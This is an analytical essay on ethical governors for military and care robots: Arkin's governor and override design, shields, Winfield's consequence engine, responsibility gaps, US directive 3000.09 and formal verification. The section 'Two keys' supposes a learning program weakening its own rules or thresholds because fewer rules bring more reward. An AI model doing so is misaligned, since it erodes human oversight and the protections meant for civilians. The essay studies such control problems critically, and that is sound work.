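The researchers chose two tasks in which honesty and kindness can conflict. In one, a robot plays a game with a child and must decide whether to lose on purpose, depending on how the child seems to feel. In the other, it helps an older person practise sorting pills, where deceiving the person might reduce frustration but could compromise safety. The researchers planned to collect the cases by presenting the same situations to between 100 and 200 members of the public. Ethics experts would separately work out what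 each theory recommends, and the researchers would compare the robot's choices with both groups' answers.

One of the project's research questions was whether a robot's ethical performance improves with experience. Of Arkin's later plans, this project is the closest to after-action reflection. *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next*, an extended abstract from the project, suggests that a robot could individualise its ethical reasoning using the dilemmas it has faced and the solutions it applied. Both papers describe only plans, so they offer no evidence that this works.

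A robot that stores past cases still has to generalise from them. A hedge resembles a van if the robot compares what the two can hide, but not if it compares their shape and colour. Someone has to choose the measure of similarity, and that choice determines how broadly the robot applies the lesson.

Case-based reasoning usually reuses plans that succeeded, which could also lead the robot to repeat a dangerous one. Before its accident, the delivery robot may have passed a thousand vans at full speed without hitting anyone. It would then have a thousand cases in favour of doing so again and one against. The designers would have to make the collision count for far more than a safe journey, and decide how much more.

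Individualised reasoning would also make these machines harder to certify. Two care robots could leave the factory identical and treat the same patient differently a year later, so certifiers would learn less about one from testing the other.

### Shields and normative supervisors

Many robots now learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. A robot rewarded for punctual deliveries is likely to learn to speed past vans. A shield is a program that filters the learner's actions before the robot carries them out, much as an ethical governor does. Engineers usually compute the shield in advance from a formal safety rule and a model of the robot's surroundings.

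A shield blocks actions that break the rule immediately and actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. The delivery robot needs 3 metres to brake from 4 metres per second to 2. A filter that checks the speed only when the robot reaches the van would act 3 metres too late, but a shield would start slowing the robot in time.

A normative supervisor filters a learner's actions in a similar way, but its rules are written in a logic of obligations and permissions. This logic can express exceptions and priorities, for example that the robot may exceed the speed limit beside hiding places when an ambulance is behind it. Like ETHAN, the supervisor can choose the least serious violation when every available action breaks some rule.

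These tools help engineers install a rule and check it against the others. At the junction with the fence, the computation would show that no speed satisfies both rules once the robot has entered, so the shield would keep it from entering. The engineers would learn of the conflict before anyone encountered it.

But people have to write the rules, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the model. In a model where nobody ever stands behind a van, driving past one at 4 metres per second is provably safe. After the accident, the engineers would have to correct the model before a new shield could help.

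Neither GenEth nor a shield traces a cause. Balkenius and colleagues argue that a moral robot must understand responsibility and causation, and outline how it might learn these by watching others. In their example, a robot sees one agent hit another, notices a cry of pain, and holds the attacker responsible. That is plausible when the robot can observe both the blow and the pain. The van accident is harder because a space the robot couldn't see into made its speed dangerous.

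### The first victim, and the shortage of later ones

Learning from harm cannot prevent the first harm. In *Ethical Machines?*, Tubert (2018) writes that ethical artificial intelligence requires people either to be able to codify ethics as a set of rules or to value a machine's ability to make ethical mistakes, so that it can learn as children do. She finds neither path very promising.

The choice is less stark for the delivery robot, because its makers could write down the rules they know and learn others from simulations, near misses and the accidents of human drivers. A robot can also learn from another robot's collision. These methods reduce the number of victims, but someone has to think of simulating a person behind a van, and the accidents that still happen are likely to be ones nobody anticipated.

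It is also hard to tell whether a new rule works, because serious wrongs are rare. Suppose the robot hits one person for every 100,000 hiding places it passes. Even if the new rule had no effect, the robot would have a 37% chance of passing the next 100,000 without hitting anyone. That chance falls to 5% over about 300,000 hiding places, which would take more than eight years at 100 a day.

A fleet of 1,000 robots would need three days. This is a strong argument for pooling experience between machines, which Arkin's adaptor does not do. But pooling would also spread a bad rule from one badly investigated accident to every robot in the fleet. It also helps much less in war, where attacks are fewer and every battlefield is different.

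### Whose complaints become rules

The robots can learn only from wrongs that someone detects and reports. If the residents of one district complain about every near miss and those of another don't know whom to call, the robots will become more careful only in the first district. People who dislike the robots could also report invented incidents until the robots avoid their street.

In a war, the reports would come mainly from the robot's own side, which may not report everything. Arkin cites a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General in which just over half of the soldiers (55%) and a minority of the marines (40%) agreed that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. He uses the survey to argue that robots could behave better than people. It is also a reason to doubt that troops would give a robot honest feedback, although they may be more willing to report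 a machine than a comrade.

Choosing good teachers only partly solves this problem. Arkin and colleagues considered having a robot model the behaviour of an ethically competent person, perhaps through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their actions. They worried that the robot could pick up cultural biases and might fail to apply what it had learned to new situations. A survey of the public is biased towards typical behaviour. Most drivers pass parked vans faster than they should, and a robot that copied them would repeat the accident.

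### Prohibitions that pile up

If every accident adds a prohibition and nobody removes any, the robot will do less and less. Suppose each review adds a rule that wrongly blocks a random 2% of useful deliveries, independently of the other rules. After 50 reviews, the robot could make only 36% of those deliveries, even though each rule would have seemed minor when it was added.

Narayanan (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, raises the related objection that built-in commands not to cause harm leave a robot with no course of action in situations nobody programmed it for, or where every option causes some harm. Prohibitions from past accidents don't fix this, because they only rule out actions. A robot that comes across an injured cyclist might have fifty rules about speed and distance but none about calling an ambulance.

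As Arkin's group described it, after-action reflection would add only prohibitions. A robot meant to protect or care for someone would also need its reviews to add obligations and to narrow prohibitions that turned out to be too broad.

### Two keys

Narrowing a prohibition makes the robot more useful but also weakens a protection. A program that can rewrite its own rules might weaken them by mistake, or because it learned that fewer rules bring more reward. The same danger arises when a language model amends a robot constitution.

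Arkin's design guards against this for the laws of war by requiring "two-key" permission for any change to them in long-term memory. The phrase suggests that two people must agree, as two officers must turn their keys to launch a nuclear missile. Arkin also told Communications of the ACM that two people would have to sign off before a robot used a weapon it had refused to use.

This requirement limits after-action reflection. If the robot may not change its long-term rules, its conclusions are only suggestions until two people approve them. Requiring approval seems right for removing or narrowing a prohibition, but it may be too slow for adding an urgent one, because the robot could repeat the error while awaiting approval.

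The design already allows a way around this, because short-term memory, which holds the rules for the current mission, can also contain prohibitions, and the two-key requirement does not cover it. A robot could add a provisional prohibition there by itself, and two people could later move it to long-term memory, rewrite it or drop it. The prohibition would lapse at the end of the mission unless someone carried it over, which would also keep bad rules from accumulating. The robot could not use this ability to remove its protections, since an extra prohibition cannot permit an attack that another rule forbids. However, a new prohibition could still lead the search to a worse attack, as in the example with the bomb.

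The two keys would have to cover the thresholds and definitions that the rules depend on, as well as the rules themselves. If a learning program changed the distance that counts as "within proximity" of a cultural landmark from 500 metres to 50, the rule in long-term memory would be unchanged, but most of its protection would be gone. Lowering the certainty threshold for identifying enemy soldiers would weaken the protection of civilians in the same way. Arkin's list of unsolved problems includes adapting the robot's "behavioral control parameters" along with its rules, so this kind of learning was one of his goals.

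## Who can override the governor and who is responsible

In Arkin's design, people in command communicate with the robot through the responsibility advisor, both before a mission and when they want to overrule the governor during one. Arkin and colleagues wanted the advisor to show who is responsible when people order an unethical attack that the governor has blocked, or when the robot makes an unethical attack by itself because someone wrote or applied a rule badly.

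### What the operator signs

The prototype takes an operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks whether this person may run the mission.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The advisor shows the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language. The operator accepts each one and then sees news stories about similar cases, with the laws that applied.
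4. The operator does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the training date.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

Obligations get the most attention because the robot can't attack without one and because operators should already know the standing prohibitions from training. The full design would also show what ethicists thought of similar past missions.

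Operators share responsibility in this scheme with whoever wrote the rules of engagement and whoever translated them into logical form. This matters because a rule stated in plain language can leave out important details. Suppose a programmer has defined "within proximity" of a cultural landmark as 100 metres, and a bomb wrecks a chapel 150 metres from its target. The operator accepted a rule about nearby landmarks but may never have seen the 100-metre figure.

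Arkin's group had an experimenter pose as a new user and checked only that the advisor displayed the right rules. One test used the cemetery scenario, and the other was based on a video in which an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. Someone then instructs the pilot to kill the wounded man. The advisor showed the rules that protect prisoners and the wounded. Operators might click past such screens without reading them, as people often do with software licences. Later experiments were to test whether operators would read the screens or behave better afterwards.

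### Stopping an attack and forcing one

An operator can stop an attack that the governor has permitted. Arkin described this negative override to Communications of the ACM as "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". One person can use it immediately, without giving a reason.

A positive override forces an attack that the governor has blocked. The procedure is deliberately slow. The advisor shows each prohibition the attack would break, and the operator must tick them off one by one. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, then send separate coded authorisations. The advisor reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities, which Arkin hopes will discourage illegal attacks. From then on, the robot counts as an extension of the soldier, and the people who overrode the governor accept all responsibility for what it does.

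Arkin and colleagues combine the governor's decision and the override using an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Off | Robot cannot fire |
| Hold fire | On | Robot can fire |
| Fire | Off | Robot can fire |
| Fire | On | Robot cannot fire |

Giving one switch two opposite effects is risky. Suppose the governor permits an attack on some soldiers, and the operator presses the override button to stop the attack because something looks wrong. A moment later the robot detects that the soldiers are surrendering, and the governor changes its decision to "hold fire". If the override is still on, the second row of the table applies and the robot can fire, even though the operator wants to stop the attack and the governor forbids it.

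A programmer could avoid this with two separate signals:

fire = (G ∨ F) ∧ ¬S

G means the governor permits the robot to fire, F means two people have ordered it to fire, and S means someone has pressed the stop button. Whenever S is true, the robot holds fire, whatever the governor decides.

### Time and information

A stop button helps only if someone has time to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes drones from the American company Anduril, which advertises teams of them under a single operator. If an operator supervised 20 drones and the governor permitted each one attack every ten minutes, the operator would have an average of 30 seconds to consider each attack. Critics raised this kind of worry at a hearing in Washington in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics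 warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

More time does not help if the information is wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

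If a governor had blocked that attack, Ramos might well have overridden it, and a superior who had heard the same reports might have agreed. Suppose two people would each approve 10% of bad overrides. Both would approve only 1% if their errors were independent, but the figure could be close to 10% if they relied on the same reports.

Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, because he thinks it takes judgement that machines lack. But he writes that an AI system that flagged contradictions between his reports might have changed the outcome. A governor could give such a warning by reporting that it had not identified the target with enough certainty, unless its own sensors had produced the same error.

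The two-person rule protects against one reckless operator, but much less against a superior who wants the attack. In the Apache video, one person told another to kill a wounded man, and those two could have been the two key-holders.

### What remains of the guarantee

Two determined people can use a positive override to make a robot break the law, even though the governor can stop the robot from doing so on its own initiative. Arkin and colleagues recognize this problem and generally recommend against using the override. They suggest that "it may be wise to omit it entirely", so that the robot can only err by holding fire.

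The argument for an override comes from Walzer, who allows people to override the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". The software has no test for a catastrophe, so two people would have to decide whether they were facing one, and the pressure they were under would make it easy to think so.

A more ordinary reason to keep the override is that the coded rules are stricter than the law in places, so breaking one isn't always a crime. An override could save the refugees in the earlier example, whose attackers were shooting from beside a mosque. Without it, the commander would have to send soldiers or a crewed aircraft. Leaving out the override seems the better design where such help is close, but the choice is harder for a robot guarding people far from any help.

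The designers could also allow overrides for only some rules. An emergency might justify an attack near a mosque, but it is hard to imagine one that requires killing a wounded prisoner. Each override should expire after the attack it was meant for, because leaving the rule off would expose every other mosque on the robot's route. Most respondents in Moshkina and Arkin's survey wanted robots to be able to refuse unethical orders, but that ability is of little use if the person who gave the order can override the refusal.

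### The responsibility-gap argument

Recording who accepted responsibility helps only if it is fair to hold that person responsible. Two philosophers have argued that it may not be fair to blame anyone. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name. His argument concerns machines that learn:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's actions only if they can foresee and control its behaviour well enough.
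2. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience after it leaves the factory.
3. Its makers and operators can then no longer predict or control what it will do.
4. So it is unfair to hold them responsible for what it does.

Sparrow applied a related argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly take the blame for the wrongful deaths it causes.
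2. Blaming the programmers is unfair if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if it makes choices they didn't program.
3. Blaming the commander is unfair because the commander's orders did not determine which target the machine chose.
4. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so armies should not use such weapons.

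Arkin and colleagues reply that Sparrow overlooks the possibility of building the laws of war into the robot. They add that cruise missiles and the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, already use force with some autonomy, and people don't generally consider them unethical. The comparison is weak for a robot hunting fighters in a town. A Phalanx crew has a good idea of what the gun will shoot at, and Sparrow thinks the commander of an autonomous robot would lack that knowledge.

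### Accepting a risk and keeping a record

People can be responsible for a risk without controlling the outcome. An artillery officer can't control where every shell lands, but is responsible for using artillery next to a village. Similarly, a commander who deploys a robot known to misidentify one target in a thousand is responsible for accepting that error rate, and a manufacturer who conceals the rate is responsible for concealing it.

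Civilians will sometimes die even when everyone has taken proper care. If the robot malfunctioned, their deaths were an accident, as when a well-maintained missile goes off course. Sparrow's argument applies only if the robot made something more like a choice. To explain why we shouldn't then blame the robot, he compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for adults to bear all the blame but isn't mature enough to bear it alone.

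That comparison doesn't fit the governor very well. The governor checks statements against a list that people wrote, so it is hard to find any choice that is the machine's own. The comparison fits the perception software better, since nobody wrote down how a trained classifier should tell a fighter from a farmer.

Records help because they show what each person decided. Just Security gives the example of a commander who approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular tank formation. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and it might start searching for them one by one. If it then breaks the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible. In Arkin's design, the commander would have to choose between an obligation to attack "this formation" and one to attack "any tank in this area", and the record would show which one the operator accepted.

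But a record can also lead people to blame the wrong person. In the earlier example of the town, unrepresentative test images led the robot to treat civilians as identified fighters. The advisor's record would name an operator who had agreed to attack identified fighters and knew nothing about the images. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that legal and moral responsibility may diverge when AI takes part in such decisions. An army could make that operator legally responsible for every death, but this wouldn't make the blame fair, particularly if the operator was not free to refuse the mission.

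Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it, although his snipers and machine-gun team had also been mistaken. His case supports the view that commanders can answer for errors they didn't make. But his snipers could also explain what they thought they saw and share the blame, which a robot in their place couldn't do.

### When the robot's rules have changed

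Matthias's argument is about learning, so it applies more to a robot that corrects itself than to one with fixed rules. The adaptor that Arkin's group built only switches weapons off, which a commander can anticipate. After-action reflection would go further and might lead a robot to act on a rule that none of its designers wrote.

Arkin and colleagues respond by restricting learning. They advise against using neural networks, or other methods whose results people can't read as rules, in any of the ethical components. The adaptor may change the explicit constraints only between missions, and the advisor must explain each change to the operator before the next mission. They quote Matthias's concession that people can check and correct a machine that stores its facts and rules as symbols.

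These restrictions pass responsibility for a new rule to the people who accept it, but those people may not foresee its effects. In the earlier example, a ban on releasing bombs from the south led the governor to a deadlier release from the east. An operator could have read and accepted the ban without foreseeing this.

The restrictions also don't cover the perception software, which today usually relies on neural networks. If engineers retrain the classifier between missions, the label "enemy soldier" may apply to different people, even though the rules on the advisor's screens haven't changed. This kind of self-correction widens the responsibility gap unless someone tests the new classifier and takes responsibility for the result.

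### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets the US military's policy on these questions. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

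The human judgement can therefore come before launch. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive does not require a human "in the loop", and that its drafters deliberately left the phrase out. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reads the standard more strictly, as requiring that people can understand a weapon, intervene and override it. The directive's text partly supports this reading. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and a weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask for more input. However, only the definition of "operator-supervised" weapons includes the ability to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

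Most autonomous weapons that use lethal force need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems. If changes to a weapon's algorithms take it outside the earlier approval, the officials must review it again. Smaller changes still require tests to check that safety features haven't got worse. A robot that rewrote its rules after every mission would therefore need frequent testing, and someone would have to decide when the combined changes required another review.

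Under the directive, any of four senior officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the special reviews in cases of urgent military need. The defence act for 2026 includes a section on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. But in July Just Security still described the requirement as part of the directive, as did the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

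On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July. The department does not appear to have published a new version since, though it may have issued one without much notice. A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) complained in June that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without Congress.

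The word "appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of human judgement depends on the situation. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to be more specific in its June 2026 draft of the next defence act, which would require ways to intervene in or end an attack, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a central store of reports on failures and near misses.

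Much of this resembles Arkin's stop button and mission records. But manual control could also let a single operator fire after the governor had blocked the shot, unless the designers added something like the two-person rule. The House committee's draft would extend the directive to mission planning, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In Arkin's design, this is when people draw the kill zones and decide how much each target matters.

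### Schwarz on what it means to be responsible

The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, thinks the debate has focused too much on compliance of this kind. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for making a pledge in return. On her account, being responsible means answering to other people, including those an attack harms, and treating them as human beings instead of data points. She argues that scholars have written a great deal about the responsibility gap without closing it, because they keep returning to legal requirements and "responsibility by design". An act can be lawful and still be wrong, and she worries that the label "responsible AI" could empty ethics of its content.

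Her criticism applies to the responsibility advisor. Operators answer to their superiors and to military lawyers, while the people they may kill appear only in an estimate of expected damage. Better records would not change whom the operators answer to. The objection also applies to much human warfare, since an artillery crew rarely answers to the people it shells.

Records could still help victims or their relatives get an explanation. In the earlier demonstration, the governor permitted a bombing that might kill the people in a parked taxi. Relatives of anyone killed would have a better chance of learning why if the army had kept the damage estimate and the name of the person who authorised the mission, and was willing to disclose them. Arkin's design sends automatic reports to outside authorities only after an override, which the attack near the taxi didn't need.

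## Governors that simulate consequences, and what has been proved about them

Arkin's governor checks a proposed attack against a list of rules and accounts only for harm the robot itself would cause. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, set out to build a robot that would also step in when someone was about to get hurt. His robots simulate each possible action, estimate how everyone nearby would fare, and favor the action that would do the least harm. He calls the component that does this a consequence engine.

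### How the engine chooses an action

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe an engine that runs alongside the robot's controller. The controller can work without it, but the engine can overrule its choices. Several times during a task, the engine goes through these steps:

1. A tracking system supplies the positions and movements of the robot, the people and the obstacles, and the engine copies them into an internal model. The model is a simulator that contains the robot, its controller, the people and the surroundings.
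2. The engine takes one possible action and simulates what would happen if the robot carried it out, including what the people would do in the meantime.
3. It scores the result for danger, separately for the robot and for each person.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every other action.
5. A few lines of logic compare the scores, and the engine passes the preferred actions to the controller.

Suppose a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four possible actions. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

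| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

The robot first checks whether the person is equally safe whatever it does. If so, it chooses an action that is safe for itself. If not, it takes the action with the lowest score for the person. Here that is "ahead right", so the robot bumps into the person to prevent the fall. If the robot were too far away to help, every action would score 10 for the person, and the robot would keep itself out of the hole.

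A fixed prohibition on touching people would have ruled out the only action that helps. Arkin's governor also treats doing nothing as always acceptable, whereas the engine gives standing still a bad score if somebody falls as a result. In the earlier example of gunmen attacking a refugee camp, an engine that modelled the gunmen and the refugees would score holding fire as deadly.

The drawback is that no action is forbidden outright. Suppose the robot could save the walker only by running into a bystander. An engine that adds up everyone's scores would compare 4 with 10 and hit the bystander. Arkin's absolute prohibitions are meant to prevent this kind of trade-off, at least for hospitals and other protected places.

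In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield gives a practical reason for judging actions by their consequences. A simulator can estimate consequences, but it is much harder to see how to build a robot that reasons from duties or virtues. The method is limited to harms a simulator can represent. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation can predict collisions but isn't an effective way to assess threats to a person's free will, or to privacy within a family. A robot that scored only physical danger would keep trying to take a smoker's cigarette away. They suggest that a robot helping someone at home might instead check that the smoker knows the risks and then leave them alone.

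### Two robots, then three, and a hole

Winfield and his colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, wheeled robots small enough to hold in one hand. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and contained a "virtual hole", 60 centimetres square, that existed only in software. One robot, A (for Asimov), had the engine. Another, H, stood in for a human. H could not detect the hole, but it automatically turned away from anything close in front of it, so A could save H by getting in its way.

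The engine ran every half second and simulated each action 10 seconds ahead. The simulator was about 600 times faster than real time, so each run could cover 300 simulated seconds, enough to test about 30 actions. Each action meant driving to one of 30 points on a grid around the hole and A's goal.

On its own, A went around the hole to its goal every time. When H headed for the hole, A always left its route, deflected H and then continued to its goal. For the third trial, the researchers added another stand-in, H2, and sent both H and H2 toward the hole from the same distance. Winfield and colleagues report that A saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs. It saved both in 3 runs (9%), only one in 16 and neither in 14.

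| Robots saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

A often had time to save one robot but failed to settle on which. The engine did not store its previous choice, and the two rescues looked about equally good, so A could turn towards H, then H2, and reach neither. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, a blog post with videos of the trials, calls this "dithering". A succeeded mostly by luck. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first.

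The researchers could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they left it out because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics, not engineering convenience. That is a good reason not to let a programmer decide whether a robot saves children before adults, but a weaker reason to have no rule at all. On almost any view of whom to save first, a coin toss would be better than losing both people in 42% of cases.

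The successful rescues also depended on favorable conditions. Overhead cameras tracked the robots, a laptop ran the simulations, and the researchers had programmed the hole into the model, so A could not have responded to a new one. The simulations moved H in a straight line at a constant speed. H's actual movement differed slightly, but the engine restarted from H's real position every half second, which kept the errors small. Most importantly, H always turned away when A came close, whereas a person looking at a phone might walk into A and fall over it into the hole.

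### Humanoid robots and Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to two real NAO robots, each about 60 centimetres tall. They used Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics as a test code, without claiming that real robots should follow them. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey humans, and the third requires it to protect itself, but earlier laws take priority over later ones.

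The arena had two small tables, A and B, and the researchers declared one of them dangerous. The helper robot worked out where the "human" was going from the direction of its gaze. It then considered up to five destinations about once a second: the two tables and three points on the human's predicted path. For each one it calculated the human's safety as

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance in metres between the dangerous table and the place where the human would end up. S is about 0.08 at the table itself, 0.75 at 36 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If S was 0.75 or less, the robot ignored everything except the human's safety. Above that value, it considered whether it was obeying orders and how safe it was itself. The constants were arbitrary, though Vanderelst and Winfield say that other values gave similar results.

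| Human's behaviour | Helper's goal at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still, gives no order | Dangerous table | Goes to the safe table |
| Stands still, orders helper to the dangerous table | Dangerous table | Obeys |
| Walks to the dangerous table | Safe table | Stops the human, then goes to its goal |
| Walks to the dangerous table, orders helper to the safe one | Safe table | Stops the human first, then obeys |

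The paper plots five trials of each experiment. The helper ran the same code in all of them and behaved as intended. In the third experiment, it went closer to the danger than the human did. The helper changed its destination only if the best option beat the next best by at least 0.2. A similar margin might have helped the dithering e-puck by keeping it headed for one robot unless the other became clearly more urgent.

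These trials show that the scoring works when the world matches the model. The human walked in a straight line and stopped half a metre from the helper because the researchers had programmed it to. It moved at 3 centimetres per second and the helper at 8, whereas an adult walks at well over a metre per second. The controller and governor were also not as separate as they look. As Dennis and Fisher note, the controller had to suggest the rescue points, so it already contained some ethics.

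Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls this robot's ethics extremely fragile, because a single typing error in the scoring code could reverse its priorities. Careful experiments might catch such an error, but twenty trials cover only a few of the situations a robot could meet.

### Checking every case

Formal verification can cover every case, at least within a model. In model checking, one kind of formal verification, a program goes through every state the model can reach and tests whether a stated property holds. For example, two traffic lights at a crossing can each be red, amber or green, which gives nine combinations. To test whether the lights can ever both be green, a model checker works out which combinations the control program can produce. If both lights are green in any of them, the checker shows the sequence of steps that leads there; otherwise, it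 has proved that this can't happen in the model.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied this method to the consequence engine. Their model checker worked on Java programs, so they rewrote the engine in a small language of their own that ran on Java. The new version first selects the possible actions that are best for humans, then narrows these to the ones that are best for the robot. This improves on the 2014 logic, under which two rescues that were equally good for the person would both pass even if one put the robot in the hole.

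They replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares and a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and at each step each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. What it did prove was a conditional statement: if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, that human does not fall in. ("Belief" here means only a statement stored in the program.)

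A second tool calculated how often each human fell. The first human never did, but the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, which left the hole between it and the second human. These falls don't contradict the theorem, which covers only cases in which the robot has a safe path, but someone who read only the theorem might expect the robot to rescue people much more reliably.

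The researchers also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: a fall or a collision, for a human or for the robot. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 for all four. In every case where the engine chose an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole, all the other actions would have done so too.

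This proof is more general, but it concerns the rewritten engine, which filters actions in stages. The program on the e-pucks added up weighted scores for danger and distance. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in the rewritten version. It looks only one action ahead, so it could approve driving into a narrow passage from which every way out means hitting someone. It always puts humans first, so a robot would let itself be destroyed to avoid coming slightly too close to a person. It also adds up the harm to all humans. If a bump scores 4 and a fall into the hole scores 10, it would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three others, because three bumps total 12.

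### An aircraft without brakes

The best-known proof in this field is about an unmanned aircraft and appears in Dennis, Fisher and colleagues' *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. The aircraft's ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, and ethical reasoning starts only when no ordinary plan is available or those plans fail. A planner then proposes new plans and labels each with the harms it risks, and ETHAN, the ranking system mentioned earlier, chooses between them.

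In one case, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, lights line both sides, and a staff member has wandered onto the ground to the right. The harms, from least to most serious, are damage to the aircraft itself (1), hitting airport equipment (2), hitting a person (3) and hitting a crewed aircraft (4).

| Plan | Harms risked | Most serious |
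|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Turn right | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Continue straight on | 4 | 4 |

ETHAN compares the most serious harm in each plan, so it turns left. If two plans tie, it compares how many harms of each rank they risk. In another case, the aircraft is low on fuel and must land in a field with power lines, in a field with people or on an empty public road. The road and the field with power lines tie at rank 4, for damage to critical infrastructure, but landing in that field also risks hitting objects on the ground, so ETHAN chooses the road.

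The researchers used a third case for the formal proof. In it, another aircraft approaches head-on and keeps coming after the drone turns right as the rules require. The other aircraft could appear or vanish at any point, and any of the drone's plans could succeed or fail. The checker went through 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each property. Together, the properties establish that the agent carries out a plan it knows to be unethical only when it has no ethical plan, and that it then picks the least unethical one.

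Nallur objects that this approach assumes a single context, foreseen by the designers, and only one plan that could apply. The researchers do assume that the aircraft is in one known phase of flight at a time, but he is wrong about the plans, because ETHAN's purpose is to choose between several.

A more serious simplification is that ETHAN records whether a plan risks a harm, but not how likely or severe the harm is. A tiny risk of hitting a person therefore counts for more than the certain destruction of every light on the runway. The planner could leave out tiny risks, but then whoever sets the cut-off is making an ethical decision that the proof doesn't cover.

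### A proof for a working robot

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, combined the two lines of work. They describe their controller as the first of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning. They wrote the decision rules for a NAO robot in Python, which roboticists commonly use, and built a tool that automatically converts the rules into a form the model checker accepts. The rules don't have to be rewritten by hand, but the proof still relies on the converter being correct.

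Their ethical layer also has its own planner. If every action from the controller would leave the human in danger, the planner generates three points where the robot could intercept the human. This removes the need to hide rescue points in the controller. A recorder logs each option, its scores and the rule used to choose between the options.

Bremner and colleagues successfully repeated the four earlier experiments and added a fifth, with an extra rule that favours meeting points where the robot can arrive early and wait. In the fifth, the robot chose a point closer to the danger than before, but it met the human directly on the path instead of from the side. They report one representative trial of each experiment.

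The work of verification grows quickly with the number of options the model compares. With two options, the model had 1,192 states, and checking each of Asimov's laws took under a minute. With three, the researchers abandoned the check after a week. They then added assumptions, such as that if option 1 is safer than option 2, and option 2 is safer than option 3, then option 1 is safer than option 3. This cut the model to 1,708,076 states, still more than 1,400 times as many as with two options, and checking each law took between 64 and 76 hours.

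In the rescue experiments, the robot compared five options (the two tables and three meeting points), but the checker did not cover the case of five. Bremner and colleagues consider checking three enough, because the planner adds three. They may well be right, since the software compares options in pairs and an error would probably show up with three.

### What the proofs leave open

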